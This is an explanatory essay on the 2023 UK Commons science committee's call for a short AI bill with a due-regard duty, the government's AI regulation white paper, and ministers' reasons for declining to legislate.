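# The Commons science committee's 2023 call for an AI bill and its critique of the AI white paper

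## The March 2023 white paper and the committee that examined it

In August 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, asked the government to introduce a short bill on artificial intelligence (AI) that November, but the government declined. The committee made the request in an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), which welcomed the government's plans for AI but warned that they already risked falling behind the technology.

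Ministers had published those plans five months earlier, on 29 March 2023, in a white paper, the British term for a policy paper in which a government says what it means to do, often before it drafts a law. The committee and the government both wanted existing regulators to oversee AI under a common set of principles, and the government expected Parliament to back those principles with a legal duty at some point. They disagreed mostly about when Parliament should do so.

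### What the committee could do, and how a bill gets started

The House of Commons has a select committee for each government department. According to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, each has up to eleven members, who examine the department's spending, policies and administration. Only backbenchers, MPs who hold no government job, may sit on them. The governing Conservatives held a majority on the science committee when it criticised the government's plan in 2023. They had six members, including the chair, Greg Clark, while Labour had four and the Scottish National Party had one.

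A select committee picks its own subjects, invites written evidence, questions witnesses and publishes a report with recommendations. It can send for people and papers, but according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*, this power does not cover ministers, and committees have no real means of enforcing it on anyone else. Governments have promised to reply to every report within 60 days, but they often take longer. The interim report came out on 31 August 2023, and the UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* dates the reply to 16 November, 77 days later.

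A select committee cannot make law. Both Houses of Parliament must approve a bill, and the monarch must give Royal Assent, before it becomes law. Any MP or peer can introduce a bill, but the government plans its own bills one session at a time. The UK government's *Legislative process* describes how. A department that wants a bill bids for a place in the programme. A Cabinet committee weighs the bids, considering among other things how developed the proposals are and whether ministers could get a similar result without legislating. The Cabinet settles the list about a month before the session opens, and the King then reads it out in the King's Speech, which the government writes. The Hansard Society's *What is the King's Speech?* notes that ministers may also introduce bills not listed in the speech at any time in the session, under the same procedure.

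Parliamentary sessions normally last about twelve months. The one that opened in May 2022 ran longer, which the Hansard Society attributed to political turmoil and poor handling of legislation, so the next King's Speech fell on 7 November 2023. The Cabinet would usually have settled its list of bills by early October, about five weeks after the committee published its report and before the government's 60 days to reply had run out. That left little time to start a bill from nothing, and the committee could more realistically hope to speed up one that officials were already preparing.

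### The white paper's design

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the UK government's white paper, began by describing AI in terms of two traits, adaptivity and autonomy. AI systems are adaptive because developers train them on data, where they find patterns that people often cannot follow. Some are also autonomous, making decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control. The government did not give a legal definition of AI because it was not writing rules for particular technologies and so did not need one.

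The government proposed to regulate the uses of AI and refused to assign a level of risk to whole sectors or technologies. It gave the example of critical infrastructure, where an AI system might perform a low-risk task such as spotting superficial scratches on machinery. Similarly, a chatbot that handles queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis.

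Five principles were to guide regulators in judging those uses:

- *Safety, security and robustness*: systems should work reliably and securely, and someone should keep checking the risks for as long as they are in use.
- *Appropriate transparency and explainability*: the people concerned should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand how the system reaches its decisions.
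- *Fairness*: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- *Accountability and governance*: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
- *Contestability and redress*: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome. The government added that its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress at this stage.

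The white paper proposed leaving AI to sectoral regulators, the existing bodies that each oversee one industry or field of law, such as medicines, financial services or data protection. They would apply the principles within their present powers, mainly by issuing guidance, and no law would oblige them to do so. Ministers decided against a new AI regulator, arguing that it would bring complexity and confusion and would probably get in the way of bodies that already knew their fields.

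The white paper uses a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, to show how this might work. The company sells software that shortlists job applicants, and the software may discriminate against groups that employers have seldom hired in the past. Under the framework, the government would encourage the equality regulator, the data protection regulator and the inspectorate for employment agencies to write joint guidance, which would depend on all three choosing to cooperate. The guidance could cover what information the firm should give and how it should look for bias.

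To hold the system together, the government planned six central support functions, which it would at first run itself:

- monitoring whether the framework worked
- assessing AI risks across the economy
- scanning for new trends in the technology and for gaps in the response to them
- supporting testbeds and "sandboxes", schemes in which firms try out new products with regulators' help
- educating businesses and the public
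- keeping British rules compatible with those abroad

The detailed chapter lists seven instead of six. The extra one is helping regulators apply the principles consistently, which includes finding where a regulator's remit, powers or skills fall short.

Ministers already knew from their own research that many regulators had potential gaps in AI expertise and organisational capacity. Some regulators had also told them that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles. The lack of a statutory basis is the harder problem for a voluntary scheme, because goodwill and training do not give a regulator new legal powers.

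The framework's other weakness was its handling of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers train on vast amounts of data and others adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind tools such as ChatGPT are examples. The framework was built around regulating uses of AI, which is difficult when one model has thousands of them, and the government conceded that foundation models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. It still called specific action premature, but it promised to monitor the field closely and raised the possibility of a legal duty to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

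### The promised duty, the timetable and the reasons for waiting

The government expected to legislate for a due-regard duty after an initial period without one, and "when parliamentary time allows". The duty would legally require regulators to take the five principles properly into account when they act. A regulator would have to show that it had considered each principle, but could then decide that its sector needed no action. The government thought the duty would give regulators a clear mandate, and it would partly answer those who doubted that regulators had a legal basis to act.

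Ministers would not introduce the duty if monitoring suggested that the framework worked well enough without it. In the white paper, the government anticipated introducing a duty, but Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State responsible, wrote to Greg Clark the same day and said only that one "may be required" (Donelan, 2023, *Publication of AI Regulation White Paper*).

The timetable had three stages. In the first six months, to the end of September 2023, the government would respond to its consultation, issue the principles to regulators with initial guidance, publish a roadmap for setting up the central functions and study how able the key regulators were to do the work. Between six and twelve months, it would encourage those regulators to publish their own guidance and would consult on how to measure the framework's success. After twelve months or more, it would deliver a first version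 of all the central functions, a draft register of AI risks and the first monitoring report, in which it would consider whether new law was needed.

Under the government's plan, its main evidence for or against a due-regard duty would not arrive before the spring of 2024, months after the King's Speech of November 2023. Anyone who wanted that speech to include the duty was asking ministers to legislate before they had run their planned test.

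The UK government gave several reasons for not legislating at once. It said new "rigid and onerous" requirements on businesses could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond quickly as the technology changed. Sir Patrick Vallance, until recently the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned in a review that rushing to regulate AI would risk stifling it. Industry strongly preferred to start with non-statutory measures. Ministers also wanted better evidence before deciding on any statute, and trusted Parliament to pass targeted measures later if needed.

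The worry about onerous requirements on businesses is an argument against laws that bind businesses, but the due-regard duty would have bound regulators. The duty might have affected firms indirectly by making regulators more active, but that is a much weaker objection. The point about evidence is stronger, because a statute would add little if regulators were going to apply the principles anyway, and the only way to find out was to let them try for a while.

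### The inquiry and what witnesses said

The committee launched its inquiry on 20 October 2022, some weeks before the release of ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. By the time of the interim report, it had published more than 100 written submissions and heard 24 witnesses in person, including researchers, business people, campaigners and people affected by the technology. The members opened their report with a paragraph written by ChatGPT to show that the tool was impressive but not yet a perfect substitute for their own work. In her letter to Clark, Donelan called the inquiry a valuable resource for developing the white paper.

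Google and Microsoft supported the government's general approach, and the committee quoted both companies in its chapter on the white paper. But the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), which predates the committee's change of name, shows that their witnesses appeared on 22 February 2023, five weeks before the white paper came out. By then the government had published only an outline, in July 2022. Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, favoured principles that would support innovation "while ensuring guardrails". Adrian Joseph of BT, who also sat on the government's advisory AI Council, praised ministers for a sector-specific stance that avoided heavy regulation.

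Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK cited as a precedent Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into human embryology, which had produced principles that outlasted the science of the day. It is an odd precedent for a scheme with no statute and no new regulator, because Warnock's work led to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which set up a licensing authority for the field.

Milward also said twice that regulation should apply to the use of AI and not to the AI itself. The second time, he was answering Dawn Butler, a Labour member, who had suggested that self-regulation by social media companies had not worked. Microsoft had just made a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Rules on use apply first to whoever deploys a model, and only then, if at all, to the company that built it, so developers' approval is weak evidence that such rules are enough.

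Two of the witnesses the committee quoted spoke after the white paper was published. Coran Darling of the law firm DLA Piper, who gave evidence on 10 May (UK Parliament, *Oral evidence transcript*, 2023), called the approach "non-linear" and liked the flexibility it gave regulators to work out their own best practices. Michael Birtwistle, a former government official working at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, appeared two weeks later. Birtwistle saw many advantages in judging AI by its context but told the committee that implementation would be the key challenge. Because the public had to be able to trust these technologies, Birtwistle argued, it was worth investing in regulators' ability to oversee them.

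Others had made similar points before the white paper appeared. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, said regulators were still working out what technical skills they needed. Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade body for technology companies, wanted formal structures for coordination, perhaps an enlarged Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which already brought together the regulators for competition, data protection, communications and financial services.

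The APPG AI's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) records a similar mix of approval and concern at a meeting in Parliament on 13 June, held by an informal group of MPs and peers separate from the committee. The speakers broadly agreed that the five principles were the right ones. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, objected that ministers had treated them all alike. The meeting heard that some principles already have a firm legal basis while others have none, and a regulator has little to enforce when no law supports a principle. Leslie also wanted the government to distinguish the largest technology companies from the small firms that depend on them.

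The group had asked its members beforehand whether the white paper struck the right balance between risk and opportunity. Slightly more than half agreed that it did, though judging by the percentages, only about 28 people answered. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, backed the federated model and called the white paper a good starting point, but he wanted money for the regulators. He compared the task to a marathon in which the leaders run so fast that everyone else has to sprint to keep up.

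## The committee's case for a short AI bill in November 2023

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had no quarrel with the white paper's basic design. Setting up a new regulator takes time, so the committee thought it sensible to start with the existing ones, many of which were already working on AI. It wanted the government to move faster, and to check whether regulators had the legal powers the plan assumed. Set out as steps, the argument in paragraphs 102 to 108 and 124 of the interim report goes like this:

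1. Relying on sectoral regulators is a sensible start, though it may need stronger central coordination than the white paper offered.
2. It will work only if those regulators have enough staff, money and legal power to apply the five principles, so the government should carry out a gap analysis covering all three.
3. The government itself expects to need a law, at the least to place a due-regard duty on regulators.
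4. If that law misses the session opening in November 2023, it is unlikely to arrive before late 2025.
5. AI is developing so fast that the white paper's approach already risks falling behind, and a long delay would make this worse.
6. In the meantime, rules made elsewhere could become the de facto standard and be hard to displace, even if Britain could have offered better ones.
7. The government should therefore put a tightly focused AI bill in the November King's Speech.

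Ministers had already said much of this in the white paper. The committee added an argument about the parliamentary timetable and a stronger warning about foreign rules, and its case depends mostly on those two points.

The committee admitted that the best response to each problem was not yet obvious, but it still wanted to act quickly. It pointed to social media, which had grown for about 20 years before governments took serious steps against its harms. The Online Safety Bill was still going through Parliament in 2023. By contrast, the committee considered the regulation of human embryology after the 1984 Warnock report a success. But Parliament took six years to turn that report into an Act, about twice as long as the delay that worried the committee.

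### The calendar

The law limits a Parliament to five years from its first meeting. The Parliament sitting in November 2023 had first met in December 2019, so it had to end by December 2024. Sessions normally last about a year, which left room for one more full session before an election. Any bill unfinished when Parliament dissolved would fall, and the next government would have to start again.

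In an interview for PoliticsHome's *Government Urged To "Get On With" Regulating AI*, Clark said that if the election came in late 2024, a new law could reach the statute book in mid to late 2025 at the earliest. The committee chose the later end of that range, which was more than two years after its report and nearly three after the white paper.

The King's Speech was a less strict deadline than the session, since ministers can introduce a bill that the speech does not announce. Clark kept pressing for an AI bill after the speech omitted one. Landi (2023), in *Lack of AI Bill disappointing, says technology committee chairman*, quoted him urging the government to commit to a bill in its response to the white paper consultation.

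These dates also left little time for the government's plan to wait for its first monitoring report. That report would come in spring 2024 at the earliest, so a short bill could perhaps have passed before an autumn election, but only if officials had already prepared it. The committee asked the government what work departments had done on the possible contents of a bill. It also asked whether legislation would come "in the next Parliament", although the surrounding paragraphs make clear that it meant the next session.

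Clark gave another reason for acting before the election at a press briefing covered in Computer Weekly's *MPs say UK at real risk of falling behind on AI regulation* (2023). He warned the parties against taking opposing positions on AI rules, because companies might hesitate to invest if they suspected that the British approach would last only until the next change of government.

### What the bill would have done

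The committee never drafted its bill, but it wanted the bill to include the due-regard duty at a minimum, plus "any further requirements that may emerge". It called the duty a government commitment and argued that this commitment alone justified a bill. This slightly overstated the government's position, because ministers had said they would drop the duty if regulators managed without it.

A duty to consider principles is also much more limited than a new power. For example, a deepfake (a realistic but fabricated video) of a candidate could spread online a few days before an election. The committee called such material a significant threat to democratic contests. Paul Fleming of Equity, the performers' union, told it how someone could turn still images of a politician into a video of a speech that never happened.

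The Electoral Commission, which oversees campaign finance in the UK, has no general power to regulate the truth of what campaigners say. If the due-regard duty applied to the commission, it would have to show that it had taken account of transparency, safety and the other principles. It could satisfy the duty by publishing advice for voters, or by deciding that its field needed no action. It still could not order a platform to take the video down or make anyone reveal who had made it. Parliament would have to give a regulator new power to do that, and decide how far the power should extend to political speech.

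The government had given an example of the same problem in its white paper. Road safety law works by licensing human drivers, so it does not fit a car that drives itself. The government accepted that regulators could not fix this alone, and said more generally that some gaps might require changes to regulators' remits or further legislation.

Clark later described the bill as though it would deal with regulators' powers. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023), he said the committee had wanted a short bill "to make sure existing regulators' powers are up to date". Landi quoted a version of the statement without that phrase, in which the bill would simply establish the due-regard duty. The interim report mentions new powers in its gap analysis, not in its paragraph about the bill. But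 Clark had already connected the two in August, when he told PoliticsHome that all the regulators needed the right powers, "not just some of them", and that ministers should legislate to close any gap.

Officials could have drafted a due-regard duty in the autumn of 2023 without learning anything more about the regulators. To draft new powers sensibly, they would first have needed a gap analysis to find out which ones were missing, and the King's Speech came less than ten weeks after the interim report.

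One way round this is an enabling Act, which lets ministers fill in the details later through secondary legislation. Computer Weekly quoted Clark as wanting at least "targeted and minimal enabling legislation". That would have been quick, but MPs would have been voting for powers before knowing exactly what they were. The committee did not discuss whether the speed justified this.

### Twelve challenges and one duty

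The committee was enthusiastic about some uses of AI, especially in diagnosing disease, discovering drugs and saving teachers time. It also drew twelve challenges from its evidence and told the government to address every one:

The committee identified twelve challenges for AI governance: bias; privacy; misrepresentation, including deepfakes; access to large datasets; access to computing power; "black box" systems whose results cannot be explained; whether code should be open-source; copyright; liability for harm; employment; international coordination; and the possibility that AI threatens human life.

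Clark told reporters that the government needed to go beyond its five principles, which were more abstract than this list. Yet the only measure the committee specified for its bill was a duty to consider those same principles.

Such a duty would bear directly on perhaps four of the twelve challenges. The fairness principle covers bias and, because it includes respect for legal rights, much of privacy. Transparency covers black boxes. Accountability covers part of liability, although regulators' guidance cannot settle who pays damages when a developer and its customer blame each other. The safety principle might also cover deepfakes and threats to life, but only where a regulator is already responsible for dealing with them.

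Most of the other challenges need different tools. University researchers who cannot afford enough computing power need money, and workers whose jobs disappear may need retraining. International coordination is a matter for diplomacy. The committee asked ministers to invite as many countries as possible to their AI safety summit that autumn, and wanted a separate forum where liberal democracies could discuss their security.

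Clark gave copyright as an example of an area where existing powers might need updating. According to Computer Weekly, Clark said that case law was well established for someone who passes off another person's song as their own, but that there was little on a composition that draws on the work of hundreds of thousands of people. It might also be impossible to trace whose work a model had used. A regulator could consider fairness carefully and still be unable to resolve such a case.

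Even on bias, a duty on regulators helps only where a regulator is clearly responsible. The committee heard in May 2023 that the Metropolitan Police had used live facial recognition six times that year, with four correct alerts, no false ones and two arrests. The software compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist, and the police set the threshold for how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, which had tested the software, said it began to show bias against black people at low thresholds. He believed the force had not been using thresholds that low. The campaign group Big Brother Watch disputed this, saying the disparity became significant below 0.6 and the police had used thresholds as low as 0.55 in 2017 and 2018.

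A regulator might well want to set a minimum threshold, but it is not obvious which one would. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) lists policing among the public services overseen only by an uneven network of regulators. The institute found similar gaps in recruitment, retail and the work of central government departments, such as deciding benefit claims. A due-regard duty would not fill these gaps, because it would bind regulators and these fields have no single regulator.

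### The warning about European and American rules

In August 2023 neither the European Union nor the United States had passed a general law on AI. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the EU's institutions were still negotiating the text. The draft sorted AI systems by risk, banned some uses and put transparency obligations on generative tools such as ChatGPT. The committee noted reports that the EU might agree the Act later in 2023 but not bring it fully into force until 2026. On those dates, a British law passed in late 2025 would still have come before the EU's rules fully applied. But companies prepare for laws well in advance, so the EU's agreed text could have started to shape their products much sooner.

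American action was mostly non-binding. In October 2022 the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, with five principles on matters such as discrimination and data privacy. Like the British white paper, it offered principles and no new legal obligations. In May 2023 the White House met the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI and called on them to develop AI responsibly. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, had outlined a framework and promised to start turning it into legislation that autumn. By the time of Clark's briefing, the Biden administration also had voluntary safety agreements with large technology companies.

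The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's press release, *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed*, described both the EU and the US as "pressing ahead with legislation", which overstated US progress. As a precedent for its warning, the release cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which the committee said had become established and was then hard to depart from. The comparison is imperfect because the GDPR applied in Britain as binding law while it was an EU member. British ministers were also trying to loosen their inherited version in 2023, through a bill that the Ada Lovelace Institute thought would weaken people's protection against harmful AI decisions.

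The committee offered little evidence that foreign rules would become the default. It cited a single written submission, from an association of technology law teachers, for its statement that the EU and US were likely to set the global standard in practice. The committee also quoted several strong criticisms of the EU's draft. Hugh Milward of Microsoft called it "a model of how not to do it". Katherine Holden of techUK found it too centralised and said its fixed list of high-risk uses would date quickly. In June 2023, executives from 150 businesses wrote that the European Parliament's version would impose disproportionate costs on companies and damage Europe's competitiveness.

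All these critics had a commercial interest in lighter rules, or spoke for companies that did. If they were right about the draft, Britain had more reason to avoid ending up following it, which helps the committee's case. But Holden's objection also supports waiting, because new technology tends to make a list obsolete if it is written into law early. The committee could reply that its own bill would contain no such list.

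That reply exposes a gap in the argument. A de facto standard is a rule that companies follow in practice, but a due-regard duty contains no rule for companies, so a software firm in Berlin or California could not comply with it. The duty might have prompted British regulators to write guidance that foreign firms and governments found worth copying, and Clark hoped that Britain could promote a model for others. But this would have taken years and depended on the guidance being good. If the aim was to compete with the AI Act as an international standard, the committee needed a bigger bill than the one it asked for.

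### Support for a statutory duty

Eight of the committee's eleven members met on 19 July 2023 to settle the text. Five were Conservatives, including Clark, and three were Labour. They agreed to all 124 paragraphs without a recorded vote. The Conservatives had a majority and could have removed the call for a bill, but none of them forced a vote on it.

The committee was "unconvinced" that a pause in AI development to let regulation catch up was deliverable. It also thought governments should take leading developers' calls for regulation seriously, but remember that established companies sometimes use regulation to keep newcomers out.

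Outside Parliament, several groups wanted a statutory duty, and some wanted much more. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended one in July 2023, six weeks before the interim report. It thought there was a strong possibility that, without new legislation, regulators would have to set aside any principle that seemed to conflict with their existing legal duties. That is a better argument for the duty than the committee's, which rested mainly on the government's stated intention to introduce one.

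But the institute thought a duty to "have regard" would be too easy to satisfy on its own, because a regulator could simply tell the government that it had considered the principles when setting its strategy. The institute wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against set measures and to publish data so that others could check that progress. It also asked ministers to consider giving all regulators a common set of powers, including powers to demand information from AI companies. Inspecting an AI system may require access to its code and data, but education regulators, for example, could not compel organisations to publish or hand over particular data.

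The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2023), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, told the government to make the principles legally binding. It wanted a requirement to build safety into AI systems from the design stage, instead of a duty on regulators to have regard to the principles. The public seemed to favour legislation too. In a national survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 62% of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, though the question did not distinguish between a duty on regulators and rules for companies.

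The UKRI TAS Hub, a publicly funded research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, agreed that a duty would strengthen regulators' mandate. But it worried that putting the duty into statute might make it harder for regulators to adapt as AI changed.

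## The government's case for waiting

The King's Speech of 7 November 2023 contained no AI bill. In *The King's Speech 2023* (2023), the government devoted one sentence to AI, promising that Britain would keep leading international discussions about developing it safely. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in Research Live's *UK risking being 'left behind' on AI regulation without new laws* (2023) that the country could fall behind the US, the EU and others.

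The speech also included the usual line that other measures would follow, and at a hearing the next day Clark asked whether an AI bill might be one of them. Emran Mian, the senior official for digital technologies at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there were no current plans for one. Yet Donelan, his Secretary of State, said repeatedly that autumn that the government would have to legislate on AI eventually, so she had to justify only the delay.

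### Testing agreements instead of a bill

On 1 and 2 November the government had hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Nine developers also agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. Britain turned its existing taskforce into an AI Safety Institute to do its share of the testing, with £100 million for that financial year and the next.

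Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had represented the Prime Minister in preparing the summit, explained the urgency to the committee. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of $60 million, and then tested it for six months. Clifford expected developers to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much to train, and nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. OpenAI had faced little competition while it tested GPT-4, but now each month of testing would lose it sales. Companies also knew too little about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them properly.

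According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), Donelan told MPs on 9 November that a bill would take about a year, while the next models were due within six months. She told Clark, "There is a lot that we can do without legislation," and gave the testing agreement as an example.

If a law takes a year, the government has good reason not to rely on a bill to make the next models safe, but the delay is a poor reason to have no bill at all. Ministers can negotiate with companies while officials draft a law, and the longer a law takes, the more reason there is to start early. The committee's bill would also have done little about frontier models, because it was meant for the regulators of medicines, data protection and other fields where people were already using AI.

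The testing agreement had no legal force either. Clifford told the committee that in theory the companies "can renege and walk away from it tomorrow", although he believed they had signed in good faith. Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour in the Commons, asked how ministers would make a new company join, or stop an existing one from leaving. Donelan called the agreement "monumental" and the start of a process, but described no way to enforce it. In its final report in May 2024, the committee said that reports of the institute struggling to get access to unreleased models would be a major concern if accurate.

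Clark praised the summit but kept returning to AI that was already in use. At the November hearing he raised a voluntary standard under which public bodies publish records of the algorithms they use. By his count, they had published six in more than a year. Mian accepted that the standard was voluntary and that there was more to do. If ministers could not get public bodies to follow the government's own voluntary standard, it was optimistic to expect better compliance from companies.

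He also thought the Americans were ahead. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and a draft that followed would require every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. The draft covered uses such as facial matching, asylum decisions and the screening of tenants. Biden had done this without a new law from Congress, so the comparison supports Donelan's claim that a government can do a lot without legislation, as well as Clark's complaint that Britain was slow.

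### Whether regulators had enough power

Tracey Crouch, a Conservative member of the committee, asked Mian why the government thought an AI bill was unnecessary. He replied that "we have not yet seen evidence that regulators lack the powers" to deal with the harms they were seeing. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, had explained how that law applies to training and using AI, and had taken at least a couple of significant enforcement actions. The competition regulator had published an initial report on foundation models. Mian said the government would reconsider if regulators found harms they lacked the powers to address.

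It is sensible to wait for evidence that powers are missing before asking Parliament for them. But before the white paper, some regulators had made a different complaint, that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the five principles. The due-regard duty was meant to address that complaint.

Clark then asked about individual regulators. Mian said the Information Commissioner needed no additional powers, so Clark asked to see the department's assessment. Mian first offered to take the request back to the department, then said the department could address it in a letter or in its response to the white paper consultation. Clark next asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election. Mian did not know, and said the department was still considering the question. The government had therefore ruled out a bill for the whole session before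 it finished checking whether regulators needed one.

Clark said that all these regulators had received their powers before the recent advances in AI, and that it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if none of those powers needed changing. Mian replied that the Online Safety Act, passed two weeks earlier, had given new powers to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and that bills on digital markets and data protection were on their way. He called the decision on further legislation "really finely balanced". Clark thought the new powers proved his point, and asked why every other regulator would be fine if Ofcom and the competition regulator had needed them.

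Clark made the stronger case in this exchange, but he did not name a power that regulators lacked. His argument from probability is a reason to check regulators' powers, and only then, perhaps, to legislate. He came close to saying this when he conceded that regulators might already have the powers they needed, but said the committee thought it "worth checking that rather than assuming it".

He followed up on 10 November with the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Letter to the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2023), on the governance of AI. Donelan replied on 24 November, and the committee published her letter on 6 December.

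An MP had meanwhile asked in a written question about the evidence for Mian's claim. Bhatti (2023) answered for the department on 29 November in *Artificial Intelligence*, citing the Information Commissioner's guidance, the medicines regulator's roadmap for AI in medical devices and the competition regulator's report. These examples show that regulators were active, but not what a regulator could do if a company ignored its guidance. Bhatti also said that the government was still finding out how ready regulators were, and might later consider extending their remits or adding to their powers.

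Donelan appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December with Sarah Munby, her department's most senior official. Clark asked whether they would publish the gap analysis of regulators' powers that the committee had recommended. Donelan said they had not done one "as formally as you are identifying". She argued that a single analysis might be wrong within months because AI was changing so quickly, and said the department was examining the question continually.

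Munby said officials were going through the regulators systematically, and some regulators had decided, as they gained expertise, that they did not need a power they had originally wanted. She said most regulators already had laws that required particular outcomes. Data protection law, for example, required fairness, so companies using AI needed guidance on how to comply, which the Information Commissioner could write without new powers. She added that officials would of course have acted if they had found three clear gaps.

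Clark replied that the Covid pandemic had shown the value of preparing systematically for unpredictable threats, and asked the department to share its analysis and keep it up to date. Munby said only that it might at some point be appropriate to share more. This was a weak answer, because if the officials' work was as systematic as she said, they could have published what they had and revised it later. The white paper had also promised to study the key regulators' capabilities by the end of September.

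### Scale, skills and familiar harms

At the November hearing, Clifford doubted that regulators needed new powers because, outside frontier AI, the technology mostly changes the scale of harms rather than their kind. People want medicines to be safe and effective whether a human or a machine designed them, and a medicines regulator can already require that. It might need new skills and more staff to deal with AI, but a new law would not provide them.

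Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative member, had heard a similar view on the committee's visit to the US in September, when Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told members that almost all the necessary regulation already existed and that AI was a tool like any other.

The argument works well for medicines, but less well for Clifford's other example, a hypothetical fake photograph of Clark that might put off voters. Clifford assumed that the Electoral Commission had powers to intervene, though he admitted knowing nothing about the commission. It has no general power to do so. AI did not create that gap in the law, so in a sense Clifford was right that the harm was familiar, but the gap can do much more damage when anyone can make fakes than when fakes are rare. Katherine Fletcher, another Conservative member, observed that a decent fake had once taken skill and a long time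 to make, which kept the numbers down.

Some uses of AI, like the white paper's self-driving car, also differ in kind, and more training for the officials who license drivers would not address that difference.

Mian pointed out that regulators would need better skills with or without a new law. The committee could therefore accept most of what Clifford said about skills and still want a bill.

### The one-clause bill

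Donelan also objected that an early law could stifle innovation and fix the wrong rules in place. On 9 November she told the Commons that ministers needed to understand the problems better "before we insert long-term fixed solutions".

Clifford had explained the economic worry the day before. Small companies build products on top of other companies' models rather than spending hundreds of millions of dollars to build their own. If the law required each of them to run expensive checks, only the largest companies might survive. He wanted governments to put the burden on the few developers who could afford it. He thought the EU's AI Act and Biden's order were open to the criticism that they tried to anticipate every harm, "right down to the two-person SME" (a small or medium-sized enterprise).

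This is a serious objection to a law like the EU's, but the committee had not asked for such a law. At a minimum, it wanted a bill requiring regulators to consider five principles that the government had written.

According to the committee's transcript, Clark asked Donelan on 13 December whether to expect an AI bill that session, and she said no. He then asked why she was not following through on the due-regard duty that the white paper had anticipated. She said that timing was key, that ministers did not want to "rush to legislate and get this wrong", and that some member states feared the EU's AI Act would stifle innovation.

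Clark asked how a one-clause bill could stifle innovation if it only required existing regulators to have due regard to the white paper's principles. Donelan replied that regulators had to follow legislation anyway. She said the principles were meant to make regulation more consistent and help industry know "the rules of the road", and were just a starting point.

Clark asked again what was wrong with making regulators consider the government's principles. Donelan said that this was only one of the things people might want a law to cover. Clark pointed out that it was the one the government had said it would need. "Yes, eventually we will have to get to that point," she said, but it would be "very peculiar" for a government to pass a one-clause bill on that aspect of AI alone. She argued that if ministers were going to legislate, they would surely tackle other issues too.

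Clark called this "instructive" and asked whether she now had a broader bill in mind. She said the government had not settled its contents or timing. When he raised the white paper's commitment again, she replied that it did not include the words "within this Parliament" or "in isolation". He reminded her that it did include "when parliamentary time allows", and she agreed.

Computer Weekly's *No UK AI legislation until timing is right, says Donelan* fairly reported that she "did not directly respond" to the question about innovation. She never named a company, product or line of research that the duty would have held back. Her remark that the bill would be peculiar was about how best to use Parliament's time, not about innovation. A government that expects to pass a wider AI law in a few years might reasonably prefer to do everything at once, but narrow bills are not unusual. The same King's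 Speech included one on pedicabs in London, as Rodda had complained in the Commons.

Donelan could have made two better arguments. She hinted at the first, which was that writing the principles into law might have frozen them too early if they were only a starting point, although Parliament could have avoided this by letting ministers revise the list. The second, which she did not make, was that a one-clause bill might grow as MPs and peers tried to add their own ideas about AI. That could have worried businesses even if the original clause did not.

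Donelan had an ally on the committee in Metcalfe. He told her that the government had been right to leave AI legislation out of the King's Speech, because people kept shouting "Legislate, legislate" without explaining what the law should do. This was a reasonable complaint about frontier AI in 2023, but it applies less well to the due-regard duty, since the committee had said what that duty should do. Metcalfe's support nevertheless shows that the committee was no longer as united as it had seemed in July, when its members agreed the interim report without a vote.

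### The formal reply and the conditions for a law

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had published the government's formal reply to the interim report on 16 November, between the two hearings. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *Governance of AI Report*, the government agreed with the committee's twelve challenges and listed what it was doing about them. On the bill, the government said that "rather than rushing to legislate" it wanted to learn about models' capabilities and risks while it considered what framework to adopt.

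The government expected to learn from the summit, the AI Safety Institute and the taskforce that preceded it, a paper on developers' safety practices, and its own work with the leading companies. These mainly concerned foundation models and frontier AI. They could help ministers decide whether to regulate OpenAI or Google, but they would provide little evidence on the committee's proposal, which raised questions such as whether the equality regulator needed a legal duty to consider fairness in recruitment software.

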